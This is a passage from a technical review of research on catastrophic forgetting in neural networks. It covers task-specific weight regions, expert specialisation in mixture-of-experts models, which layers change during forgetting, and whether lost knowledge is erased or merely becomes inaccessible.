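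Training on several tasks at once had a similar effect to the penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight datasets together and searched for a region for each. Even AdamW now produced small regions that worked, perhaps because training had to keep the tasks from interfering with one another. The regions overlapped very little, though those for related tasks, such as two that involved judging the sentiment of reviews, overlapped somewhat more.

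Low overlap is weak evidence by itself that tasks are separated, because tiny random selections from some 100 million weights would also rarely overlap. Stronger evidence comes from grafting one task's region into the original model, which helped with that task and a few related ones, but not the rest. Of two tasks about recognising paraphrases, the region for one helped with the other, but not the reverse. Combining the regions of several tasks kept around 70% of the gains on those tasks, although the search had found each region separately.

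Panigrahi and colleagues then tried to use these regions to prevent forgetting. They trained a model on three tasks in order: matching questions with answers (QNLI), sorting news by topic (AG News) and judging sentiment (SST-2). For each new task, they trained only the weights in that task's region that were not in any earlier task's region. The table shows the percent accuracy on each task after the model had trained on all three.

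| Training | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| One model, ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| One model, only non-overlapping regions | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

The method saved nearly all of the QNLI accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning lost. However, the test procedure guaranteed much of this. To test a task, the experimenters kept the trained weights only in the regions for that task and the ones before it, and reset every other weight to its original value. Nothing learned after QNLI could affect the QNLI result, as long as the system was told which task it was being tested on. The experiment shows that three tasks fit into small separate regions with little loss of accuracy, but not that a model separates them by itself. The middle row of the table suggests that it doesn't.

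### What experts specialise in

Mixture-of-experts language models are built with separate parts called experts. A small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to some of the experts. Designers do not usually assign subjects to experts, so any specialisation has to develop in training. Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects, such as biology, or respond mainly to particular words and grammatical patterns.

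Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that an expert usually specializes in a narrow operation. They gave a language model passages in which an expert had contributed strongly and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model then used the description to pick out new passages in which the expert would contribute strongly. This worked well for most experts. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another continued patent and legal documents, and a third completed the rules of role-playing games.

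To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences that should activate a given expert. That expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. For sentences meant for other experts, the router left it unselected 80% of the time. These results link experts to outputs, but ablation studies have shown why an expert can contribute a lot without being necessary.

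Herbst and colleagues also compared the words each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked far more distinctive when they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 groups than into 10, which they took as evidence against experts specializing in broad subjects. But finer categories generally reveal more difference between any two distributions, so part of that gap would be expected however the experts specialize.

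*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) makes a more sceptical case. It describes "standing committees", groups of experts that the router repeatedly selects together, whatever the subject. Much of the work would then go through the same experts for every task.

Measurements inside the experts partly settle the dispute. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each unit in six models by the size of its contribution, including the weight that the router gave its expert. They then took the top 6.25% of units in each layer for several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of their top units, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%. So each subject has units of its own, but the subjects also share a core of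 units larger than chance would produce.

The subject-specific units were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. For a typical subject, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the units that were important for that subject alone. On new text, the router also sent those experts more tokens from that subject than from other subjects. Shared words accounted for some of the overlap between subjects, but most of the difference remained when Zhou and colleagues looked only at tokens that occurred in every subject. The same word therefore engages partly different units in a medical text and in a program.

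The top units depended on format as well as subject. Those for multiple-choice questions and those for free-form writing overlapped by only 35% on average, even within the same subject or language. The ranking of units also kept changing during the models' initial training, even while the ranking of whole experts looked stable, so an expert can appear to keep its role while its top units change.

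### When tasks divide and when they share

Limited capacity seems to have opposite effects in two of these experiments. The halves of Béna and Goodman's network specialised when units and connections were few, whereas the shuffled-digit tasks of Csordás and colleagues began to share weights when free ones ran out. Both results make sense if limited capacity removes duplicate functions. A network with spare capacity can learn to recognise both digits in each half, or learn addition twice. When capacity is limited, the network has room for only one copy of each function, so different functions end up in different places and tasks that need the same function have to share it.

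The large recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues shared motifs without any such pressure. Their tasks had common inputs and outputs, while the LSTM that learned addition twice had separate ones for each copy of the task. That LSTM was also recurrent, so recurrence probably doesn't explain the difference. A network with common inputs and outputs avoids the routing problem, which may be why Driscoll's networks shared motifs so easily, but neither research group varied only whether the inputs and outputs were shared.

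Neither separate nor shared weights protect old tasks by themselves. Separate weights help only if later training doesn't change them, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't ensure this. For example, QNLI lost 20 points even though a few thousand weights would have been enough to hold it. Shared weights are safe when a new task can use what they already compute, as MemoryAnti could. If the new task changes them instead, it can damage every task that depends on them.

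## Which layers change most when a network forgets?

In several image classifiers, the layers nearest the output change most while the network learns a new task, and putting their old weights back restores much of the accuracy lost on the old task. In other experiments, researchers traced the loss to layers near the input. The result depends on how the tasks differ and how many layers they need.

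### Two tasks in three image classifiers

The best-known evidence that the upper layers change most when a network forgets comes from Ramasesh and colleagues, who compared, froze and reset layers in three kinds of classifier. VGG is a plain stack of layers, ResNet adds shortcuts that let activity skip some layers, and DenseNet has even more shortcuts.

Each network learned one of two pairs of tasks. In one pair, it learned five of the ten classes in the photograph collection CIFAR-10 and then the other five, with a separate output head for each set. In the other pair, it sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into the same broad groups in both tasks, using a single output head, but the contents of each group changed. For example, the aquatic mammals were dolphins in the first task and whales in the second, and the vehicles were bicycles and then motorcycles.

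Learning the second half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on the first half from 80% to 59% in VGG, from 77% to 59% in ResNet and from 87% to 48% in DenseNet. Guessing would give 20%. CKA between the old and new activity stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the upper ones. The CIFAR-100 pair showed the same pattern.

CKA alone would be weak evidence, because each layer works on the output of the layers below it, and small changes near the input can add up on the way to the output. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in language models. The interventions are more convincing. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely reduced accuracy on it, so the network could learn that task without changing them.

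In the reset test on CIFAR-10, Ramasesh and colleagues restored layers to their earlier weights, starting from the top layer in one version and from the bottom in the other. They did not reset the output heads. Restoring the upper layers recovered much more of the network's performance on the first task than restoring the lower layers.

Testing both directions matters because either reset can sometimes repair the same loss. Suppose a network has two layers that each multiply their input by a weight of 1, and its answer to an old input of 1 counts as right if the output is below 2. If training on a new task raises both weights to 1.5, the output becomes 2.25, which is wrong. Resetting either layer lowers the output to 1.5 and makes the answer right again, so a researcher who tried only one reset would blame whichever layer they had chosen.

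*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) also places most of the forgetting in the later layers and the readout, in networks trained without protection for old tasks. It found that the representations in earlier layers stayed as good or even improved.

To see what had happened in the upper layers, Ramasesh and colleagues took the few directions along which a layer's activity varied most for each task. They then computed

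overlap = ‖VᵀU‖² / k,

where the columns of V and U are the k main directions for the two sets of activity. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. In the lower layers, the two tasks shared most of their main directions. In the upper layers, training on the second task moved the activity for first-task pictures into the directions that the second task used. That activity now overlapped more with the second task's than with its own earlier version.

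Replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task, both kept the upper layers more stable. With replay, the tasks occupied more separate directions in the top layers, while EWC kept them in largely the same ones.

A network can remember an earlier task even when its upper layers change. In a constructed example, Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the second task's features to be at right angles to the first's. The final layer's weights then changed a great deal during the second task, but the network forgot nothing, as in the harmless case of the two-weight network.

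### The tunnel effect

A deeper and wider VGG network gave nearly the opposite result. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on every layer of several image classifiers. In VGG-19, the probe on layer 7 of 19 already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Deeper in the tunnel, images of the same class produce increasingly similar activity, until the activity varies along only about as many directions as there are classes.

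They then trained VGG-19 on one half of CIFAR-10 and afterwards on the other, saving a copy after each task. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of networks that combine the extractor from one copy with the tunnel from the other. Each task kept its own output head.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0 | 56.8 |
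| First task | Second task | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Second task | Second task | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Second task | First task | 50.7 | 93.7 |

Swapping the tunnel changed accuracy by at most slightly more than one point, while swapping the extractor changed it by 36 to 42 points. Nearly all the forgetting in this network therefore came from the lower layers.

The tunnel still made the lost accuracy harder to recover. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for the first task directly on the changed extractor's output, it reached 74.4%. When the same output first passed through the old tunnel, a new classifier reached only 56.1%. The tunnel's weights had not changed since the first task, but they discarded information that the changed extractor still provided, so upper layers can contribute to forgetting without changing.

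The tunnels were interchangeable only because both tasks had five classes. When a network learned seven classes and then three, the tunnel from the second task performed poorly on the first, probably because a tunnel fitted to three classes keeps too few directions to separate seven.

### From clear weather to rain, fog, snow and night

Both of these studies changed the objects in the pictures, whereas *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2023) changed the weather and lighting. Its networks labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian or one of 16 other classes. They learned first from pictures taken on dry days, then from pictures taken at night or in rain, fog or snow.

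The score was the area where the prediction and the correct label agree, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. A convolutional network without pretraining initially scored 72.0% on dry-day scenes. After training on a second condition, its score on those scenes fell to between 38.8% (rain) and 45.9% (night).

To find which layers had changed, Kalb and Beyerer ran dry-day pictures through the new network up to a chosen layer, then passed the resulting activity through the old network's remaining layers. This is equivalent to resetting all the layers above the chosen one to their old weights. When the new network had been trained on fog or snow, the combined network scored poorly if the switch came after the earliest layers. It scored better if the switch came slightly later, perhaps because the features there are more abstract and depend less on the weather. With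 still later switches, the score declined again, so the upper layers had changed too.

Much of the early damage came from batch normalisation rather than the weights. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activity using averages collected during training, and after training on rain these averages were heavily biased towards rainy pictures. Kalb and Beyerer recomputed them from a mixture of dry and rainy scenes without changing any weight, and the dry-day score rose from 38.8% to 58.2%, recovering more than half of the drop. The same correction recovered about half of the drop for night but only a fifth for fog.

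Randomly distorting the colours of the dry-day pictures during the first task also reduced forgetting after rain from 33.2 to 19.0 points, although the second stage of training was unchanged. The early layers learned features that depended less on colour and brightness, and the sharp initial drop disappeared. The state of the early layers before a new task therefore affects how much they have to change.

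### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The kind of input change explains which layers change most better than whether the inputs or the labels changed. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the inputs changed and the labels did not, yet the upper layers still changed most. Dolphins and whales differ in shape, but the photographs have much the same colours and lighting. Fog and snow, by contrast, alter brightness, colour and fine detail, which the first layers of an image network respond to.

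Separate output heads don't explain the disagreement either. Ramasesh and colleagues found the largest changes in the upper layers with both separate and shared heads, while Masarczyk and colleagues used separate heads and found the damage in lower layers. A new head can still add to forgetting, because it starts with random weights and the rest of the network adjusts to it while it is untrained. When Ramasesh and colleagues first trained only the new head, for up to five passes through the data, and then trained the whole network, it forgot less and learned the second task about as well.

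Capacity explains more of the difference. Ramasesh and colleagues used a VGG network with layers a quarter of the usual width. When Masarczyk and colleagues repeated their swaps at quarter, normal and double width, the narrow network gave different results from the wider ones. They attribute the conflict to width, since narrow layers leave less spare capacity for a tunnel. They also trained VGG with a learning rate ten times as high, which may have contributed. ResNets tend to have shorter tunnels than VGG, which fits the upper-layer forgetting that Ramasesh and colleagues found in their ResNets.

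The effect of depth depends on how difficult the task is. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of how many layers followed. Tasks with more classes generally needed a longer extractor. Shorter VGG networks performed about as well and forgot considerably less, as long as they had enough layers for the extractor. Masip and colleagues also found that depth made forgetting worse in their simulated network.

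Pretraining reduces the changes but does not confine them to one part of the network. In the road-scene experiments, networks pretrained on a large general image collection forgot less, but their earliest layers still changed. Randomly changing the images' colours protected those layers better than pretraining did.

Architecture also affects forgetting. After training on rain images, the pretrained transformer SegFormer lost 11.1 points, while a pretrained convolutional network of similar size lost 22.5. Kalb and Beyerer could not tell whether attention, the training recipe or the lack of batch normalisation made the difference.

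### Layer changes in transformers

Several recent comparisons of pretrained transformers before and after fine-tuning show the largest changes near the output. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a vision transformer that searches telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. CKA showed the strongest changes in the model's last three blocks (repeated groups of layers) and little change in blocks 3 to 9. The first two blocks also changed substantially, although probing showed that they did not yet encode the difference between lenses and other objects.

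*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of a robot-control model that output movements in different formats. Their average activity was almost identical in layers 1 to 15 and differed most in the last layer. The output format affected the late layers more than the choice of robot tasks did. Changes in the late layers when a network forgets may therefore partly reflect a new output format.

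The upper layers don't always change much. In *SliceFine* (2025), fine-tuning a language model to judge sentiment or grammar changed its upper layers considerably, but training it to recognise paraphrases left even the final layer close to the original.

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) chose which layers to train in order to test whether changes to them caused forgetting. The three comparisons above did not test this. The study used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In transformers with up to 14 billion weights, layers near the output received the largest updates, while bypassing a layer near the input did the most damage. This contrast almost disappeared in two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, where fine-tuning also changed early layers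 considerably.

Abbes and colleagues then fine-tuned models on two tasks in turn, training the same six layers both times. In transformers, training the six layers that had shown the largest updates caused significantly more forgetting of the first task than training the six with the smallest. They measured forgetting as the model's perplexity on the first task after training on the second, divided by its perplexity before that training. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. This ratio would also be lower if the small-update layers had learned the first task less well, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of training them. In Mamba-style models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text, the choice of layers made no significant difference.

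An experiment on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, seems to favour the opposite choice. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, trained it on satellite photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained. Training only the last of the 12 blocks kept 83.8% of that accuracy, while training the whole image network at a lower learning rate kept 22.3%. The weights moved further when only the last block was trained. Some of the advantage may come from learning less, because at equal learning rates last-block training reached 88.6% on the satellite photographs and full training reached 97.2%.

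The two experiments measured different kinds of forgetting. Abbes and colleagues tested a task the model had just learned in the selected layers, so training those layers again could overwrite it. Xia tested abilities from CLIP's original training, which depend on the whole network. Confining new learning to the last block may therefore protect a model's general abilities but still let new tasks overwrite recently learned ones.

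### Why the upper layers are not always to blame

| Setting | Test | Layers implicated in forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of CIFAR-10; narrow VGG, ResNet, DenseNet (Ramasesh and colleagues) | CKA, freezing, resets | Nearest the output |
| CIFAR-100, same groups with new members (Ramasesh and colleagues) | CKA, freezing | Nearest the output |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10; VGG-19 (Masarczyk and colleagues) | Swapping layers between saved copies | The extractor, in the lower part of the network |
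| Seven classes, then three; VGG-19 (Masarczyk and colleagues) | Swapping layers between saved copies | The tunnel contributes too |
| Road scenes in new weather; convolutional network (Kalb and Beyerer) | Joining new lower layers to old upper ones | The first layers, with further loss higher up |
| Satellite photographs; CLIP (Xia) | Training one block or all of them | Mostly those below the last block |
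| Two text tasks; transformers (Abbes and colleagues) | Training six selected layers | Those with the largest updates, usually near the output |
| Two text tasks; Mamba-style models (Abbes and colleagues) | Training six selected layers | No clear difference |

The same layer can play different roles on different tasks. In ResNet-34, layer 25 is part of the tunnel when the network learns the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, but part of the extractor when it learns the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As in the two-weight network, the largest changes do not necessarily do the most damage.

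*Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) expresses this mathematically for whole layers. If the layers affect the old task's loss independently, forgetting is a sum with one term per layer, each weighted by how sharply the loss curves upwards in that layer's most sensitive direction. A small change in a sensitive layer can then cause more forgetting than a large change elsewhere. Moser and colleagues recommend protecting early layers strongly and letting later ones change most, because change there tends to do less harm. Adding this to EWC and another method improved average performance and reduced forgetting.

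## Is the old knowledge erased, or can the network no longer use it?

A network that fails an old task may have lost the information the task needs, or it may still hold that information in a form its output head can't use. A small repair might make surviving information usable again, but the network has to relearn whatever was erased. Experiments have found both kinds of loss. The network tends to lose access first, which accounts for much of the sudden drop in accuracy, while the information itself usually fades more slowly.

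### Misaligned readouts

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023), Anthes, Thorat and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of loss in a four-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with a separate output head for every task. After each task, they trained new linear probes, which they call diagnostic readouts, for all the tasks. They counted any drop in the probes' accuracy as true forgetting. They attributed the rest of the loss, the accuracy gap between the old output head and the new probe, to misalignment, meaning that the representation had shifted and the old output head no longer matched it.

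Misalignment accounted for the largest part of the lost accuracy, and a new probe recovered all but a small part of the loss. To test how simple the movement was, Anthes and colleagues rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled each task's current activity to fit its activity just after training, then applied the old output head. This closed about half of the accuracy gap between the old output head and the new probe. The other half came from changes in how the examples were arranged relative to one another. A wider final hidden layer reduced every kind of change.

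Some movement does no harm at all. Suppose an output head answers "cat" whenever unit 1 is more active than unit 2. Raising both units by the same amount never changes its answer, but raising only unit 2 can. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, used this idea to split any change Δh in a layer's activity into two parts:

Δh = Δh·CCᵀ + Δh·NNᵀ,

where the columns of C are the directions that the old output head reads and the columns of N are all the others. A task with ten classes has at most ten directions in C, however many units the layer has. Most of a wide layer can therefore change without affecting that task. When Anthes and colleagues compared continual learning methods that preserved the first task about equally well, the methods that allowed more change along N learned new tasks better.

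*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* reports a similar gap on larger problems. One network learned ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but a new probe's accuracy fell much less. Probe accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning could rival that of some methods designed to prevent forgetting.

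### Deep and shallow forgetting

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call these two levels of loss shallow and deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the usual drop in the network's own accuracy, a(j, j) − a(i, j). Deep forgetting is the same drop for a new linear probe:

deep forgetting = p(j, j) − p(i, j),

where p(i, j) is the probe's accuracy on task j after training on task i.

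Researchers trained several image networks on sequences of ten tasks and varied how many old examples each network stored for replay. A small store prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting declined much more slowly as the store grew. This gap closed only when the network kept nearly all of the old data. It was much wider when the tasks shared one output head than when each had its own. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay.

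Lanzillotta and colleagues explain the gap with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Once a network fits its training data, its activity for every training picture of a class converges on the class average. The averages become equally far apart, and the weights of the output head line up with them. When the store is small, the network's activity for the few saved pictures of an old class collapses onto their average, while its activity for other pictures of that class remains spread out. The saved pictures then give the output head too little information about where to draw the boundary.

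For example, a layer with two units might place the one stored cat at (1, 0) and the one stored dog at (−1, 0). Two other cats lie at (3, 4) and (−1, −4), and two other dogs at (1, 4) and (−3, −4). An output head that labels a picture "cat" when x > 0 gets both stored pictures right but half of the others wrong. One that uses x > y/2 instead gets all six right. The stored pictures give no reason to choose one boundary over the other, but a probe trained on all the old data would find the better one.

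The averages of the stored pictures also tend to lie too far from the centre. Lanzillotta and colleagues checked the effect of both distortions by building classifiers from each class's average and spread. When they estimated the averages and spreads from the stored pictures instead of the full data, accuracy fell below that of the network's own output head.

If a network stores no old examples, its activity for old classes soon resembles its activity for classes it has never seen. The old averages lose almost all of their component along the directions that separate the current classes. What still distinguishes the old classes lies along other directions, where the new task produces no gradient late in training. Only weight decay acts there, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After k steps, the remaining signal has shrunk by a factor of

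(1 − ηλ)ᵏ,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With the values that Lanzillotta and colleagues used for one of their CIFAR-100 networks (0.1 and 0.0001), the signal would halve after about 69,000 steps.

But weight decay also helps to keep old classes apart. In the same theory, the separability of two old classes scales as

1 / (1 + β/s),

where s is the square of the shrinking factor above and β measures how far the averages of the current classes lie from their common centre. A large β increases the spread of the old examples and so blurs the difference between old classes. Weight decay lowers s, which erases the old signal, but it also keeps β from growing too large. Replay changes the outcome: if the network stores any old examples at all, the theory predicts that separability never falls to zero.

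This analysis describes networks that have trained long enough to fit their data. It doesn't cover the first training steps on a new task, when accuracy on old tasks often falls fastest.

### Spurious forgetting in a language model

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* examines those first steps with invented biographies. Each fictional person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The experimenters trained a language model on statements about 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had not seen before. Within the first 150 of 62,500 planned steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

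To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the experimenters saved copies of it throughout training. They retrained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100% on that other half, and the copy from the end of training still scored 96%. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so the model must have kept these facts throughout.

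The paper calls this spurious forgetting. It attributes the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task, rather than of the knowledge itself. It also reports that a chat model that had lost its trained safety behaviour regained almost all of it after brief further training. Later work on function vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that trigger a particular task, looks for task alignment inside the model.

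The experimenters compared the weight changes made at different stages of training. A change to a weight matrix alters a layer's output along certain directions. An angle near 0° between the directions for two stages means that both stages changed the output along the same directions, while an angle near 90° means that the changes were unrelated. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the output along nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions about the original people. Later steps changed it along different directions, especially in the bottom layers and the input embedding, which converts tokens into activity.

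A small angle can't show whether the new training reversed the old changes or continued them, because both would lie along the same directions. A map of the loss helps to settle this, because it shows that the loss on the new people fell steeply during the first 150 steps while the loss on the original people rose. The two tasks were therefore pulling the weights in opposite directions. The changes in activity appeared to start in the bottom layers and spread upwards.

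The experimenters therefore froze the input embedding and the bottom layers while the model learned about the new people. They compared this with several other methods, including EWC and one that used old questions and answers the model had generated. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

| Training on the new people | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
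| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Replay of examples generated by the model | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing preserved far more old answers than the other methods that stored no old data, but the model still got more than half of the old questions wrong. Since retraining could recover 96%, the model probably still held the knowledge for most of those questions too, but couldn't use it. Freezing more layers protected the old answers better early in training, but it slowed learning and allowed substantial forgetting later.

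The best number of layers to freeze depended on the task. When a model with eight billion weights learned eight varied tasks in sequence, freezing the bottom three layers raised its average score from 47.4 to 53.2. In a series of factual edits, freezing one layer after the first round raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51.5%. The researchers suggest that learning new facts in an unfamiliar format requires keeping more of the network trainable.

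### Do probes find old knowledge or relearn it?

A successful probe may be relearning the old task from features that later tasks supplied. Hess and colleagues argue that this explains much of the apparent durability of representations in image classifiers. They propose measuring forgetting relative to what the network gained from a task:

relative forgetting = [r(j, j) − r(j + n, j)] / [r(j, j) − r(j − 1, j)],

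where r is the accuracy of either the output head or a new probe, and n is the number of tasks learned since task j. Suppose a probe scores 70% just before the network trains on a task, 85% just after and 71% later. The drop is only 14 points, but training on the task had added only 15, so the network has lost 93% of what it gained.

By this measure, forgetting was about as large in the representations as in the output heads, except on the first few tasks. Those exceptions also look weaker because, in the experiment that left one task out of the sequence, the network ended up with nearly the same probe accuracy on that task without having trained on it.

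Hess and colleagues also tested whether the lost features would have been useful. They saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a single probe on the combined activity of all the copies. After the first task, this collection improved accuracy on an unseen task by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for a network that had learned the same sequence without keeping copies. The advantage remained when they reduced the dimensions of the combined activity. Forgetting had therefore removed features that could have helped with other tasks.

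In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes and colleagues had considered the possibility of relearning. They trained probes for each task before the network had learned it and found that features from earlier tasks did help. But probe accuracy jumped when the network trained on the task itself and stayed above the earlier level for several more tasks, which they took as evidence that the new information survived. However, later tasks can also add useful features, so accuracy could stay above that level even if the original features were gone. Hess and colleagues left the task out of training, which is a better control because it measures how much the other tasks contribute.

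The evidence from individual features is also mixed. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier's activity after each task, then checked which features were still active after later tasks. Many seemed to have disappeared. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's new activity back to its old activity. With this correction, many of the missing features became active again, which suggests that they had moved rather than vanished. The recovery became somewhat weaker as the network learned more tasks.

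The linear map was trained on old-task pictures, so the relearning objection applies here too. The map may have rebuilt an old feature from several new ones. Filus and colleagues also counted a missing feature as "decodable" if a classifier had any success in predicting when it used to be active, so the category includes features that were almost impossible to recover. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* therefore supplements its probes with comparisons of saved checkpoints and a test that resets the classifier.

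The objection is strongest for image classes, which share features such as edges, fur and wheels. It is much weaker for the biography experiment, where the retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test. Retraining could get the network to answer questions in the right way again, but it couldn't supply thousands of unrelated birthdays and employers.

### Recovery without training on the old task

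Other experiments avoid the objection by testing old knowledge without retraining on it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol could be written in several ways, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these synonyms, three of every six in the main experiment.

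The models quickly stopped producing the deleted synonyms. But when deleted synonyms appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still treated them like the remaining ones and predicted what followed almost as well as possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues could measure it from the models' own predictions, so they did not have to train a probe.

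The two kinds of loss also depended differently on the learning rate η: the time before the models stopped producing deleted synonyms scaled as 1/η, while the time before their representations changed scaled as 1/η². Random drift in the representations would explain the difference. After t steps in a consistent direction, the weights have moved a distance of about ηt, but after t random steps they have moved only about η√t. The time needed to move a given distance therefore scales as 1/η for consistent steps and 1/η² for random ones.

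Weight decay made the slow loss happen sooner, and pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented it. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between the two kinds of loss in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old knowledge partly returned by itself. They trained a transformer on two groups of fictional people, A and B. They gave each group half of the possible answers to each question, so that, for instance, people in A and people in B came from different cities. The model then learned about new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Its recall of B stayed mostly intact. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined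 slowly, without a collapse.

A small model of memory suggests why. Questions about different people share much of their wording, so the network's activity for them overlaps. Palit and colleagues represent the input for fact i as

k_i = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e_i,

where μ is common to all facts, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how much they share. The specific parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so the dot product of any two inputs is about α. As in the two-weight network, training on one fact affects another in proportion to this overlap. If the new facts all produce similar errors, training moves the activity for every old fact in the same direction.

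This common shift can hide an answer without erasing it. For an old fact whose correct answer is Boston, the output scores might be 5 for Boston, 3 for Denver and 2 for Madrid. If all the new answers come from the half that contains Madrid, the shift might add 4 to every score in that half. Madrid would then have the highest score, 6, but Boston would still score higher than Denver, and subtracting the 4 points would put Boston back on top.

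Recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales activity to a standard size. As the common shift grows, normalisation shrinks the part of the activity that is specific to each fact. This doesn't harm the new facts at first, because the model hasn't learned them yet. Once it has, the shift begins to obscure their specific parts too, so training reduces the shift and the old answers reappear. When Palit and colleagues removed normalisation from the small model, recall of A never recovered. The later decline comes from separate changes to individual facts, which keep building up.

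To test this explanation in the transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in output scores for each question type about people in A, then subtracted it. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They applied the same correction to everyone, so it could not have supplied any one person's hometown or employer, which makes this result stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a successful probe.

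Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and tracked real facts that it could already recall. When it was trained on random facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined. When it was trained on which companies made various real products, its recall of the old facts never recovered. They suggest that the type of product helped predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not remove it.

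They then removed the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's total change. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the fine-tuning. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, an edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited one with the same accuracy on the new facts. The result comes from one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products differed in other ways that might have affected recovery.

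### How a distorted readout slows later learning

Changes to the readout can also make new tasks harder to learn. When a language model makes an error, gradient descent sends a correction from the output back through the readout to the layers below. If the readout transmits that correction weakly, those layers learn slowly. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, measured the strength of this transmission for a task D as

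R_D = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²,

where g is the correction at the output and W is the readout's weight matrix. Suppose a readout has two possible answers, the first connected to one unit with a weight of 1 and the second to another unit with a weight of 0.1. A correction of size 1 to the first answer reaches the layer below at full size, giving a ratio of 1. The same correction to the second answer arrives at a tenth of its size, and the ratio is only 0.01.

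Ren and colleagues continued training a language model on about 100 million tokens of medical research text. At intervals they measured the ratio for three other tasks in mathematics, programming and following instructions. It fell steadily for all three, and later versions of the model learned them more slowly. Neither the ratio nor the speed of learning declined in the same way for medical text. The readout had therefore become less useful for tasks unlike the recent training data but still worked well for that data.

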